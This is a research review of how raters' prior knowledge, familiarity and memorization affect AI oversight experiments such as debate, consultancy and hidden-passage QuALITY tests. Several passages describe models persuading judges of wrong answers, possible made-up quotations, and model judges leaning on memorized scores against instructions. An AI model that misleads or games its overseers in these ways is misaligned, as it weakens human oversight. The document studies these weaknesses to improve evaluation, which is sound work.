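A better test would compare different people's conversations about the same question. If the participants who sent fewer messages about a question were also right more often, the question's difficulty could not be the reason. The data would allow this, because all participants in a group answered the same questions. The tests that Recchia and colleagues describe pool the conversations instead. Knowing what each participant believed before the conversation would be better still, but Bowman and colleagues did not ask.

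### Questions that few participants could answer

Recchia and colleagues asked participants about their prior knowledge in their own experiments. Both used hard questions on law, surgery and Lojban, which few participants could answer from what they already knew.

In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four two-option questions with GPT-3.5. The researchers had already asked the model every question directly, and they gave each participant three questions it had answered correctly and one it had answered wrongly. A participant who accepted all four of the model's original answers would have scored 75%. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation.

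Participants started at 55% accuracy, which means they knew about 10% of the answers after correcting for guessing. The answer-or-defer formula then gives an accuracy of 77.5%. Participants who had not seen the two arguments scored 69%, significantly below the model's 75%. Those who had seen them scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's accuracy.

Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's direct answer was wrong. With the pure strategy, they would have been right in about 19, the 10% whose answers they knew. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations. In 40 of them, the participant drew out contradictions or worked towards the answer by questioning the model in different ways. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. Only one participant reported having already known the answer.

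Participants did check the model's direct answers, but they would have been more accurate if they had always accepted them. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they answered incorrectly in about 100 of the 576 cases where the model's direct answer was right. The arguments for both options made participants more accurate when the model was wrong, with no matching loss when it was right, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis.

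Very short conversations were not more accurate in this experiment. This would be expected if the pattern in the 2022 data came from prior knowledge, because these participants had so little of it. The evidence is weak, though, since the questions may all have been too hard for differences in difficulty to matter.

The main experiment gave people more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For every question, they gave a probability three times: before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and after their online research. Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help check its answer. The freelancers' starting estimates were equivalent to giving the correct option a probability of about 54%, so most of them knew very little in advance.

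Final accuracy was 73% with the research questions and 74% without them, close to GPT-4's own 75%. After doing their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong, although their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Many participants seem to have treated a failure to find contradicting information as support. One wrote that nothing specifically disputed the AI's answer, so the AI must be correct. Experts reviewed the lists of research suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, and judged that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

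Recchia and colleagues report in the extended version that another ten people, who researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, also averaged 73%. Corrected for guessing, this means they knew or found about 46% of the answers. If they had kept those answers and taken GPT-4's for the rest, the formula would give 86.5%. The people who saw GPT-4's answer first scored far below that, possibly because seeing it first kept them from finding or trusting evidence against it. The comparison is rough, because the group was small and not randomly assigned. Two members scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%.

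### Later studies of people working with AI

Bowman and colleagues' result is unusual in research on human-AI teams. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a larger update, reports that shortfall as 0.23 standard deviations in the original analysis and 0.35 in its own. Only 171 of the update's 1,955 comparisons include a score for the AI alone, so the rest cannot show whether people did better than they would have by deferring to the AI.

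Chang and colleagues scored the person alone, the model alone, and the two together. They used 396 MMLU questions on maths, physics and moral judgement, with either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Some participants answered each question alone before discussing it with the model. After the discussion, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. In a pilot, 63 of the 66 changes from a wrong answer to a right one were to the answer the model had given. Participants would produce a similar pattern if they kept the answers they knew and otherwise deferred to the model, since the only right answers they would lose would be some lucky guesses.

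Applying the formula to these figures, again only as an illustration, gives predictions well above the scores that participants reached.

| Subject | Person alone | GPT-4o alone | Formula | Person with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78% | 99% | 100% | 90% |
| High-school maths | 41% | 85% | 88% | 73% |
| College maths | 28% | 73% | 74% | 52% |
| Conceptual physics | 55% | 97% | 98% | 84% |
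| Moral scenarios | 73% | 72% | 90% | 78% |

With Llama, the predictions were 5 to 10 points too high in maths and correct in physics, at 73%.

The main reason seems to be that people did not get the model's best answers. They could not paste the question into the chat, and they often left out information that the model needed. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which the participant wrongly answered a question that GPT-4o always got right in testing. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. A model's test score can therefore be a poor estimate of *m*, the accuracy of the answers that people receive. This is another reason not to give much weight to the close match on Bowman and colleagues' MMLU questions, because their participants also wrote their own messages.

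Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed the same data and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They estimated each person's ability to solve problems alone and with AI, adjusting for question difficulty. The two abilities were only moderately correlated. People also improved on questions that the model could not solve alone, which Riedl and Weidmann take as evidence that people were not simply adopting the model's answers.

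However, their definition of synergy includes "the joint decision of whose answer to adopt", so a pair could show synergy just because the person chose well when to answer and when to defer to the model. Their best evidence that pairs do more than this comes from questions that both the person and the model would probably get wrong alone. On those, the pairs beat the more accurate partner by 4.6 points.

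The scores for the models alone may also understate what the models can do in a chat. Riedl and Weidmann give GPT-4o an accuracy of 71%. Weighted by the number of questions in each subject, Chang and colleagues' results also give 71% when GPT-4o had to reply with a single letter after seeing five examples, but 87% when it could write a full reply, as it can in a chat. If Riedl and Weidmann used single-letter answers to decide which questions a model could not solve, the model may have been able to solve some of them in conversation, and people could have improved by adopting its answers after all.

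Riedl and Weidmann also analysed an earlier experiment in which people saw fixed AI advice with an explanation but could not ask questions. People with advice did worse than people without it on every item the AI got wrong. People who answered some items themselves and deferred to the AI on the rest would produce this result, because deferring gives up the lucky guesses they would have made alone. Someone who could spot the AI's errors should have done at least as well as people without advice. Beating the unaided group on the items the AI gets wrong is therefore better evidence of checking than a high overall score.

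Other studies show how much overlapping mistakes limit teams of people and models. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of people were right on 62.5% of items and a model on 65.3%. If their mistakes had been independent, at least one of them would have been right on 87% of items, but at least one was right on only 78% to 79%. Methods for choosing between the human and model answers were only slightly more accurate than the better of the two alone. Xu and colleagues compared three ways of combining people and a model on 122 test questions. All three did significantly better than single participants, but none did significantly better than a majority vote of participants without the model.

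Human-AI teams can also divide the work by how confident the model is. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the model rated the items it was confident about and people rated the rest. The model alone was right 87.7% of the time, and the combination reached 91.3% when an assistant showed the raters relevant evidence. But as raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and other leading forms of assistance began to do harm. A trial with new raters could therefore find a benefit that experienced raters would not get.

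## How familiarity and prior beliefs affect human judgement

The formulas so far treat knowledge as all or nothing, but familiarity with a source has other effects. Someone who has read a story may follow a muddled summary of it, believe a claim because it sounds familiar, or overestimate what a new reader would notice, even on questions whose answers they have forgotten. Psychologists studied these effects long before people began rating chatbots. Most of their evidence comes from exams, logic puzzles and quiz facts, so applying it to AI output takes some care.

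### Answering questions without the passage

To find out how often people can answer from what they already know, education researchers give them a reading test without the text.

In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* (1990), Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues report that undergraduates scored well above chance on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, without seeing the passages. Students with higher verbal SAT scores did better, and questions that were hard with the passage tended to be hard without it.

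In *"Passageless" Administration of the Nelson–Denny Reading Comprehension Test*, Ready, Chaudhry and colleagues (2013) gave 115 undergraduates two versions of a reading test that clinicians use to diagnose reading disorders. Each version had 38 questions with five options. Without the passages, students got 16 or 17 right on average, about twice what blind guessing would give. After correcting for guessing, this means they knew or could work out about 30% of the answers.

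Scores varied widely around that average, both by subject and by person. Students got about 55% of the science questions right but only about 30% of the humanities questions, or roughly 43% and 13% after correction. Students with high scores on a test of vocabulary and general knowledge got about half of all the questions right, while those with average scores or below got about 35%. An experimenter who estimated *k*, the share of items that raters already know, from the humanities questions would badly underestimate it for science.

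Ready and colleagues also describe earlier work on a children's reading test. Children with reading disorders did as well as other children on questions they could answer without the text, and did worse only on questions that required reading. Similarly, good and poor checkers of AI output could get similar results on material that both already know.

Students can also answer reading questions without the passage by using clues in the other questions, rather than prior knowledge. Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, asked students how they chose answers without the passage. Most often, students chose answers that were consistent with the other questions, or worked out the theme of the missing passage from the whole set. These strategies also worked better than the others. Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the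 Scholastic Assessment Test*, found that people guess better when they see more questions about the same passage.

Katz and colleagues defended their conclusion in *The SAT Reading Task in Question* by pointing to the high correlation between scores with and without the passages. But this correlation would also appear if good readers were better at piecing the passage together from the questions. The dispute matters for no-source baselines because raters who see several questions about one story will get some answers right by using the other questions, and the baseline will overstate what they knew. Showing each person only one question per story avoids this.

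Careful question-writing can also keep scores near chance when people have not read the text. For *PoTeC*, a German collection of eye-movement recordings made during reading, researchers asked people online four-option questions about texts they had not read. Graduates and people from other backgrounds all scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Recall works almost the same way in AI evaluation as it does in exams. A person who knows a fact can use it to answer an examiner or to check a chatbot.

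### Understanding incomplete output

Knowing the subject also helps people understand a poor description of it. In 1972, John Bransford and Marcia Johnson read people a vague account of a household task that involved sorting things into groups and not doing too many at once. People who were told beforehand that the task was washing clothes rated the passage 4.5 out of 7 for ease of understanding and recalled 5.8 of its 18 ideas, on average. People who were never told the topic rated it 2.3 and recalled 2.8. Learning the topic afterwards did not help.

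The wording was identical in every condition, so the difference in ratings came from what the listeners knew. The same thing could easily happen when people rate AI summaries. Suppose a summary of a novel says that "he finally confronts her about the letter" without having mentioned a letter. Someone who has read the novel knows who the characters are and what the letter said, so they may find the sentence clear.

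The effect on judgements of completeness is less predictable. Someone who has read the novel can notice that the summary leaves out the murder, which a newcomer can't know about. But she is less likely than a newcomer to notice a missing explanation, because she supplies it herself.

### Familiar statements

People tend to find a statement more believable if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues tested this with false statements, such as the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Participants rated repeated falsehoods as truer than new ones, even when a later test showed that they knew the right answer. The usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to read, and people take this ease as a sign of truth.

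Familiarity may lead raters to accept popular misconceptions that a model has picked up from the web. A conversation can also make a claim familiar, since a chatbot often restates its answer when the user questions it. In a debate, both sides repeat their claims, so the effects may partly cancel, but in consultancy the judge hears only one side's claims repeated. However, Fazio's participants read isolated statements without arguments or any way to check them, whereas a rater who searches the source for a quotation has better evidence than familiarity.

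### Judging for someone who does not know

Raters often have to guess about other people, for example when they score how clear an explanation would be to a beginner. The *curse of knowledge* is the difficulty of ignoring what one knows when making such guesses. In a 1990 experiment, Elizabeth Newton had people tap the rhythm of familiar songs on a table. The tappers, who could hear the tune in their heads, predicted that listeners would recognize half of the songs, but listeners recognized only 3 out of 120.

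*Hindsight bias* is a related error, in which people who know how something turned out think it was easier to predict than it was. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, compared with 57% among those who had learned that the British won.

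Both errors matter when experts design an oversight experiment or assess its materials. An expert who has just seen the answer key may think a planted error is obvious when most non-experts would miss it. The curse of knowledge may also have led the experts in Recchia and colleagues' study to overrate how much GPT-4's research suggestions would help non-experts. Tapping songs is an extreme case, though, because listeners get almost no information. A gap of nearly 50 points is unlikely with written explanations.

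### False beliefs and sound arguments

A rater may also reject a correct output because it contradicts one of her false beliefs. In 1983, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people whether the conclusions of short logical arguments followed from their premises. Only some of the conclusions were believable.

| Conclusion | Accepted when the logic was valid | Accepted when it was invalid |
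|---|---|---|
| Believable | 89% | 71% |
| Unbelievable | 56% | 10% |

People rejected many valid arguments because they did not believe the conclusion, but they were worse at spotting invalid arguments for conclusions they believed. With equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments, accuracy works out to 59% for believable conclusions and 73% for unbelievable ones. Disagreeing with a conclusion seems to have made people check the logic more carefully.

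For AI evaluation, this suggests that raters will check least where they already agree with the model. They are then unlikely to find a mistake they share with it, and when the model is right, they reach the correct verdict because they agree rather than because they checked. A rater's belief about the conclusion was not a reasonable clue in this experiment, but it can be for real outputs, which contain evidence as well as logic.

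A direct test of familiarity would ask people who have read a source and people who have not to rate the same AI outputs, then compare how many errors each group caught and how many correct outputs it rejected. Some evaluations of book summaries hire annotators who have already read the book, but they use these annotators to establish what is true and do not compare them with people who have not read it. The closest evidence on prior beliefs comes from two debate studies that recorded people's beliefs before they saw any arguments.

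### Mainstream and sceptical judges

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 Americans and selected 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. Each person judged whether factual claims were true and rated their confidence, then discussed each claim over three rounds and judged it again. GPT-4o played the consultant and both debaters, and it could cite web pages, including misinformation that supported the false side.

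Human judges were right 70.1% of the time with debate. On COVID-19 claims, debate beat consultancy by 15.2 percentage points among judges with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7 points among sceptics. Across the whole study, which also covered climate change claims, debate's advantage ranged from 4 to 10 points.

Mainstream judges were less accurate than sceptics in consultancy and about equally accurate in debate. They therefore gained more from debate, but they also had more room to improve, so the larger gain may not mean that correct beliefs helped them learn more. Neither comparison between the groups was statistically significant, nor was the difference between the two gains (*p* = 0.13).

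Mainstream judges may have lacked an advantage because some of the claims had little to do with the beliefs that separated the groups. One claim was that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus, and another was that talking can produce droplets that stay in the air for eight to 14 minutes. A person's opinion of vaccines is a poor guide to whether she knows either fact, so sorting raters by their general views does not show which answers they know.

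Debate also made people's confidence ratings more accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability that a claim is true and the correct answer (1 if it is true, 0 if it is false). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. With debate, the score improved from 0.272 to 0.231. With consultancy, it worsened from 0.266 to 0.335, so judges would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

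However, the 51 judges in the debate phase had already taken part in consultancy, and Rahman and colleagues chose them for their thoughtful engagement and well-argued responses. Some of debate's advantage may therefore come from practice and selection. The two groups had similar Brier scores at the start, which suggests that the debate judges did not know more about the claims, but they may still have been better at weighing arguments.

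### Why balance the starting beliefs

Carro and colleagues selected ten scientific topics on which most people have only weak opinions, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded research into them and then gave up. After a debate or consultancy with Claude Opus 4.5, they chose between the specific statements again. Each person judged only one session, so nothing they learned could carry over to another.

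The study included 507 people across five experiments, but its main results come from 92 people who read a debate and 80 who questioned a consultant. Average accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (*p* = 0.028). The change with consultancy, from 51.25% to 48.75%, was not significant.

| Protocol | General belief at the start | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
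| Debate | Correct | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Consultancy | Correct | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | False | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |

In the debate group, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and only four did the reverse. In consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy still raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than debate produced.

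Carro and colleagues sometimes removed people at random from the larger group to keep the numbers with correct and false general beliefs roughly equal. This balance matters because the initial mix of beliefs strongly affects the final score. In two further experiments, people also read a debate and answered the same question again before a group discussion. In the combined published figures for all three experiments, accuracy rose from 65% to 70% among the 181 people with correct beliefs and from 28% to 44% among the 143 with false beliefs. A researcher who recruited only people with correct beliefs would therefore report higher accuracy but a smaller benefit from the same debates than one who recruited only people with false beliefs.

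A balanced sample also lets researchers see harm, since a protocol can lead people away from the right answer only if some of them start with it. The sample also needs people who start with the wrong answer. Without them, there is no one to correct, and an argument that only reinforces what people already think will look successful.

But a balanced sample does not represent the raters a company would employ. If 80% of those raters started with correct beliefs, the combined figures would predict about 65% accuracy after debate, compared with 57% in an evenly split group. Researchers therefore need to publish results for each starting belief so that readers can calculate the average for another population.

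Balancing people's general beliefs did not balance their answers to the specific questions. General and specific beliefs matched only 67% of the time, and the main debate group's accuracy started well below the 50% expected from guessing. This low start makes the group's 16-point gain look unusually large. In the other two experiments, people started near 50% and gained 11 and 4 points, and neither gain was significant. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, so a gain of about ten points is probably a better estimate.

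The combined data also provide stronger evidence that debate judges did better than chance. In the main group, 53 of 92 people were right at the end, which coin tosses would match or beat about one time in eleven. In the combined data, 190 of 324 answers were correct, which is much less likely to be luck. But people who began with false beliefs were still wrong more often than right after the debate.

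Carro and colleagues also tested whether people had changed their underlying belief or only picked up one answer. A separate group of 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered another on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as the main group, but this was not significantly above chance. People who were less confident at the start seemed to gain about four points more from debate, but this difference was not significant either.

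Domain experts did not check the statements used as the answer key, so an unusually knowledgeable person could lose points by disagreeing with a wrong one. A researcher could then mistake that person's correct knowledge for a false belief.

### Model judges with little room to improve

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with models as judges. When they did not assign the models a belief, most of the models could already answer many of the questions correctly.

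| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that the correct statements were probably in the models' training data, so debate gave the models little new information. A judge that starts at 85% can gain at most 15 points, while the human judges in the main debate group could have gained almost 59.

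GPT-5.2 benefited more than the people did, relative to how much each could improve. Its 5.6-point gain amounts to 37% of its initial errors, compared with 28% for the main human group. Comparing only percentage points makes debate look nearly three times as useful to people as to GPT-5.2. Stronger judges would probably start even closer to 100% on questions like these, which would make any benefit even harder to measure.

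Limited room for improvement can explain a small gain in accuracy but not a loss. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell by about six points (*p* = 0.068), and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell significantly from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that Sonnet may have been too similar in ability to the debaters, and that smaller models may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments. They call this explanation tentative because they did not directly vary the gap in ability between judges and debaters.

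They also tried to remove the models' advantage by instructing the models to hold a correct or false general belief. Sonnet's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debate when it was assigned a false belief, and rose from 91% to 93% when it was assigned a correct one. Its answers followed the assigned belief much more closely than people's answers followed their own, so the results probably reflect obedience as much as belief. The prompt also told the judge to revise its view if the arguments were strong enough, which may have seemed contradictory.

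When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges, its accuracy with debate rose from about 70% to as much as 78.5%. But the simulated judges agreed with the real ones on only 66% of claims. Two judges with those accuracy rates would agree about 61% of the time even if their errors were unrelated, so giving a model someone's beliefs is a poor substitute for testing that person.

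### Which effects raise or lower a score

Familiarity can affect both the rater's accuracy, which studies of oversight use, and the score she gives the model, which comparisons of AI systems use.

| Effect | Rater's accuracy | Mark given to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling the answer | Rises | Becomes more accurate |
| Filling gaps | Falls if unclear output should fail | Rises |
| Believing familiar statements | Depends on how often the model is right | Rises |
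| Misjudging newcomers | Falls on questions about what others would understand | Usually rises for clarity |
| Holding a false belief | Falls | Falls for correct output and rises for output with the same error |

The effect of believing familiar statements depends on *m*, the model's accuracy. Suppose familiarity makes a rater accept an extra share *a* of the model's outputs, whether they are right or wrong. She gains on the right ones and loses on the wrong ones, so

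> change in accuracy = a × m − a × (1 − m) = a × (2m − 1)

If a rater's bias leads her to accept an extra 10% of outputs from a model that is right 95% of the time, her accuracy rises by nine points. With a consultant that is right half the time, the same bias leaves her average accuracy unchanged. The bias can thus inflate a score in a study of an ordinary chatbot but add only noise in a consultancy experiment. If a model is right less than half the time, perhaps because the experimenters chose questions that are hard for it, the bias lowers the score.

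Differences in raters' knowledge that are unrelated to the protocol being tested also add noise. In Carro and colleagues' study, the consultancy group started ten points ahead of the debate group before either had seen an argument. Comparing only the final scores puts debate 8.9 points ahead (standard error about 7.6). Comparing each group's change from its own starting point puts debate 18.8 points ahead (standard error about 8.8). The second figure is clearer evidence for debate, but it is larger partly because the debate group started unusually low.

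## Judges who are not allowed to see the source

Carro and colleagues had to balance their judges' beliefs because people already had opinions about the topics. Experimenters can avoid most of this problem by asking about something nobody has an opinion about, such as the plot of a forgotten science-fiction story. If the debaters can read the story and the judge can't, the debaters know things that the judge can learn only from them.

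### How hiding a story creates a knowledge gap

A typical experiment has five steps:

1. The experimenters choose a story that the judge is unlikely to have read, and a question that only a reader should be able to answer.
2. They offer the right answer and one tempting wrong answer.
3. They give both debaters the full story, and the judge only the question and the two answers.
4. The debaters argue for opposite answers and quote the story as evidence. Software marks each quotation as verified if it matches the text.
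5. The judge chooses an answer, and the experimenters compare the judge's accuracy with the no-source baseline and the ceiling.

Judges need the quotation check because, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater could otherwise make up a plot in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge could not detect it. Experimenters also have to limit quotation so that the judge does not end up reading the story. Michael and colleagues allowed 250 characters of quotation per turn and penalized judges slightly for each extra round. Their debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average. Judges gain nothing by deferring to a debater, since the debaters disagree and believing one at random gives 50% accuracy.

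The gap disappears if the judge has read the story. Khan and colleagues used stories mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, and never showed a human judge the same story twice, because a debate about one question can reveal the answer to another. Together with their other filters, this rule left only 200 usable questions for human judges. Model judges could answer the same questions in every experiment, since nothing carries over from one run to the next, but their training data may include the Project Gutenberg copy of the story.

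Judges may also guess the answer from its wording. Michael and colleagues told their judges how the questions were created and asked them to pick the answer that the question writer had marked as correct. A judge with a good sense of how people write wrong answers could therefore have an advantage without knowing anything about the story.

### Early experiments with partial access

The first debate experiments on QuALITY gave judges limited access to the story. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 online workers had 90 seconds with each passage. Some saw only the passage, some also saw short extracts that a writer had chosen to support each answer, and some saw both the extracts and written arguments. Workers were most accurate when they saw the extracts without the arguments. Adding the arguments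 gave no clear benefit.

A debate normally includes replies, so the same team added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Judges now had five minutes per decision and could abstain. With the passage and extracts, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When they also saw both rounds of arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

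These results are weak evidence about judges who cannot check the source, because someone who finds the answer in the passage doesn't need a debate. Parrish and colleagues also chose their 16 judges from a group of 32 based on how well they answered after seeing the passage. This probably favoured people who were good at finding answers in a text, and those people had the least to gain from the arguments.

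### Hiding the story completely

Michael and colleagues gave judges no access to the source. They recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, as debaters and judges. Nobody judged more than one question about the same story. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (*p* = 0.04). Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

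Prior knowledge can explain very little of the 84% score. In 97% of debates, the judge's starting probability was between 35% and 65%. Even if every judge outside that range had remembered the story, only 3% of the items would be known. By the formula for known items, this would raise an 84% score by about half a point.

Michael and colleagues estimated the ceiling on judge accuracy at 92.5% by asking debaters, who had read the story, whether the official answer was correct. Assuming judges would have scored 50% without help, debate closed 80% of the gap to that ceiling and consultancy closed 56%. When GPT-4 was the debater and consultant, debate no longer had an advantage, and judges were 78% accurate in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 often reused quotations and argued poorly for wrong answers.

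In 2024, Khan and colleagues got better results from models. Their main debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one a model rated most persuasive. Twenty-one people judged the debates, and GPT-4-Turbo also served as a judge without access to the story.

| Condition | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
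| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Full story | 92.5% | 89% (from Pang and colleagues) |

For the model judge, the unrounded debate score was 75.6%, so debate closed

> (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) ≈ 62%

of the gap. Khan and colleagues report a similar figure, 60%, on a larger set of 400 questions.

The human figure is much less certain. With a ceiling of 89%, debate closed 28 of the 29 points between the baseline and the ceiling, or 97% of the gap. But that ceiling comes from other readers and a broader set of questions. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly, so they expect the true ceiling to be higher. If it is 92.5%, debate closed 86% of the gap, and if it is 100%, debate closed 70%. The human baseline comes from a separate set of 24 questions, which may have been easier or harder to guess than the 47 in the main test.

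### What the no-source baselines can show

Human judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Correcting for guessing would suggest that they knew 20% of the answers, but people who had never read any of the stories could get the same score.

The judges' 60% score may be above 50% partly by luck. It is based on 480 judgements, but these cover only 24 questions, and judges with the same intuition about a question will be right or wrong together. The standard error would be about two points if every judgement were independent and about ten if all the judges always agreed. The real value lies somewhere between, so the score may not be reliably above 50%.

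Plausible wording could also produce it. Suppose 70% of judges pick whichever answer sounds more likely, and the more likely-sounding answer is correct for 18 of the 24 questions. Their accuracy would be

> 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60%

Khan and colleagues found that the order of the two answers affected human judges much more in this condition than when they had a debate to read, which is a sign that the judges were guessing. Someone who remembers the story has no reason to be swayed by the order. If judges were relying on memory, one would expect a few very confident correct answers on questions that divided everyone else.

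The baseline also served as a contamination check for the model judge. Its score of 48% was close to chance, but the model may still have known some of the answers. With 47 questions, the standard error is about seven points, so the true figure could be as high as 62%, which would be consistent with the model knowing about a quarter of the answers. The wrong options were also unusually tempting. If a model with no memory of the stories would score only 40% because of them, a score of 48% would mean that the judge knew about 13% of the answers.

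Another experiment produced a much higher baseline. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) tested a version of Claude 2 on 500 two-option QuALITY questions. Without the passage or any arguments, this "blind" judge was right 67.2% of the time, about eight standard errors above 50%, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. With arguments from two debaters, a judge scored 73.1%, and this rose to 77.7% as the debaters and the judge trained.

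Radhakrishnan also trained the blind judge on the answers to other questions, and it still scored 67.0% on the 500 test questions. If right answers shared a simple feature, such as being longer, the training should have taught the model to use it. The remaining explanations for its score are a more general sense of what is plausible, memory of the passages, or both. The experiment cannot separate these, because learning the answers to some questions would not improve a model's memory of other passages. Khan and colleagues used only science fiction and filtered their questions strictly, which may partly explain why their baseline was so much lower.

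### Whether imperfect scores rule out memorization

Kenton and colleagues extended the experiments to nine tasks of 128 questions each. In three of them, the judge could not see the article. One was QuALITY, and another was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that judges may be able to answer without the article, as Kenton and colleagues note. The other six, which included MMLU and school maths, had no hidden material. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones.

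When the article was hidden, debate beat the no-article baseline for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. On the five text-only tasks where nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate than when answering directly (*p* = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

Many of these questions come from public tests, so the judges may have trained on them. The judges scored far below 100%, which rules out complete memorization, but they could still have memorized enough to have a large effect on the results. For example, a judge that gets 80 of 100 two-option questions right could have memorized 60 answers and guessed the other 40, getting half of those right. It had not usefully memorized the 20 questions it got wrong, but nobody can tell from the score which 60 of its correct answers came from memory and which 20 were lucky guesses.

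That much memorization would shrink a true gain of 15 points on the unknown questions to 6 points overall. On a single task with 128 questions, the difference between two separately measured scores near 80% has a standard error of about 5 points, so a 6-point gain would be easy to miss.

Using the same judge for every protocol does not remove this problem, and memorization can shrink the differences between protocols more on one task than on another. Debate may therefore look more useful on QuALITY than on MMLU partly because the judges have memorized more of MMLU. The judges may also be able to work out more of the MMLU answers on their own, which would have the same effect.

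### Model judges that remember what they rate

A model judge can also have memorized the score it is supposed to work out. *Learning Personalized Alignment in Evaluating Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) tested this with films from IMDb, a website where the public rates films from 1 to 10. GPT-4 read a synopsis, rated it on the same scale, and named the film if it could. The instructions told it not to rely on any public score it had memorized.

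The researchers counted a film as memorized if GPT-4 named it correctly. They then measured the correlation between GPT-4's ratings and the IMDb scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. They repeated the test after replacing the names of characters and places, and again with shortened synopses.

| Synopsis | Films memorized | Correlation, memorized | Correlation, not memorized |
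|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.5% | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Renamed | 57.5% | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Summarized | 27.0% | 0.62 | 0.23 |

Most of GPT-4's apparent ability to judge film plots seems to disappear when it cannot tell which film it is reading about. With the original synopses, it looks like a good judge. Renaming the characters made many films unrecognizable, though a distinctive plot can still identify a film. When GPT-4 could still name the film, its ratings matched the public's as well as before.

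Naming a film is an imperfect test of memory. GPT-4 may have known a title without knowing the score, or half-recognized a film it could not name. The second possibility might explain why the correlation for films classed as not memorized fell from 0.46 to 0.22 after renaming. But the two groups also contain different films, since renaming moved more than a quarter of them from one group to the other. Famous films may also be easier to rate for other reasons. Comparing ratings of the same film with and without its names would be a better test.

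The researchers also asked GPT-4 to choose the better of two synopses, using 200 pairs of films whose scores differed by at least one point. When GPT-4 recognized only one of the films, it tended to prefer that one. With the original synopses, it chose the recognized film 22 percentage points more often than the public scores justified, and with summaries, 40 points more often. The first figure comes from only about 18 pairs, and the second from about 68. GPT-4's memory therefore not only supplied correct scores but also gave familiar films an unfair advantage, which would matter whenever a model judge compares outputs about a famous source and an obscure one.

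### Judges related to the model they rate

A judge may share much of its training data with the model it is judging, especially if one company built both. The two may then have learned the same mistakes. Suppose a judge normally catches 70% of a model's errors. If it misses half of the errors it would normally catch because it learned the same false answers, its catch rate falls to 35%.

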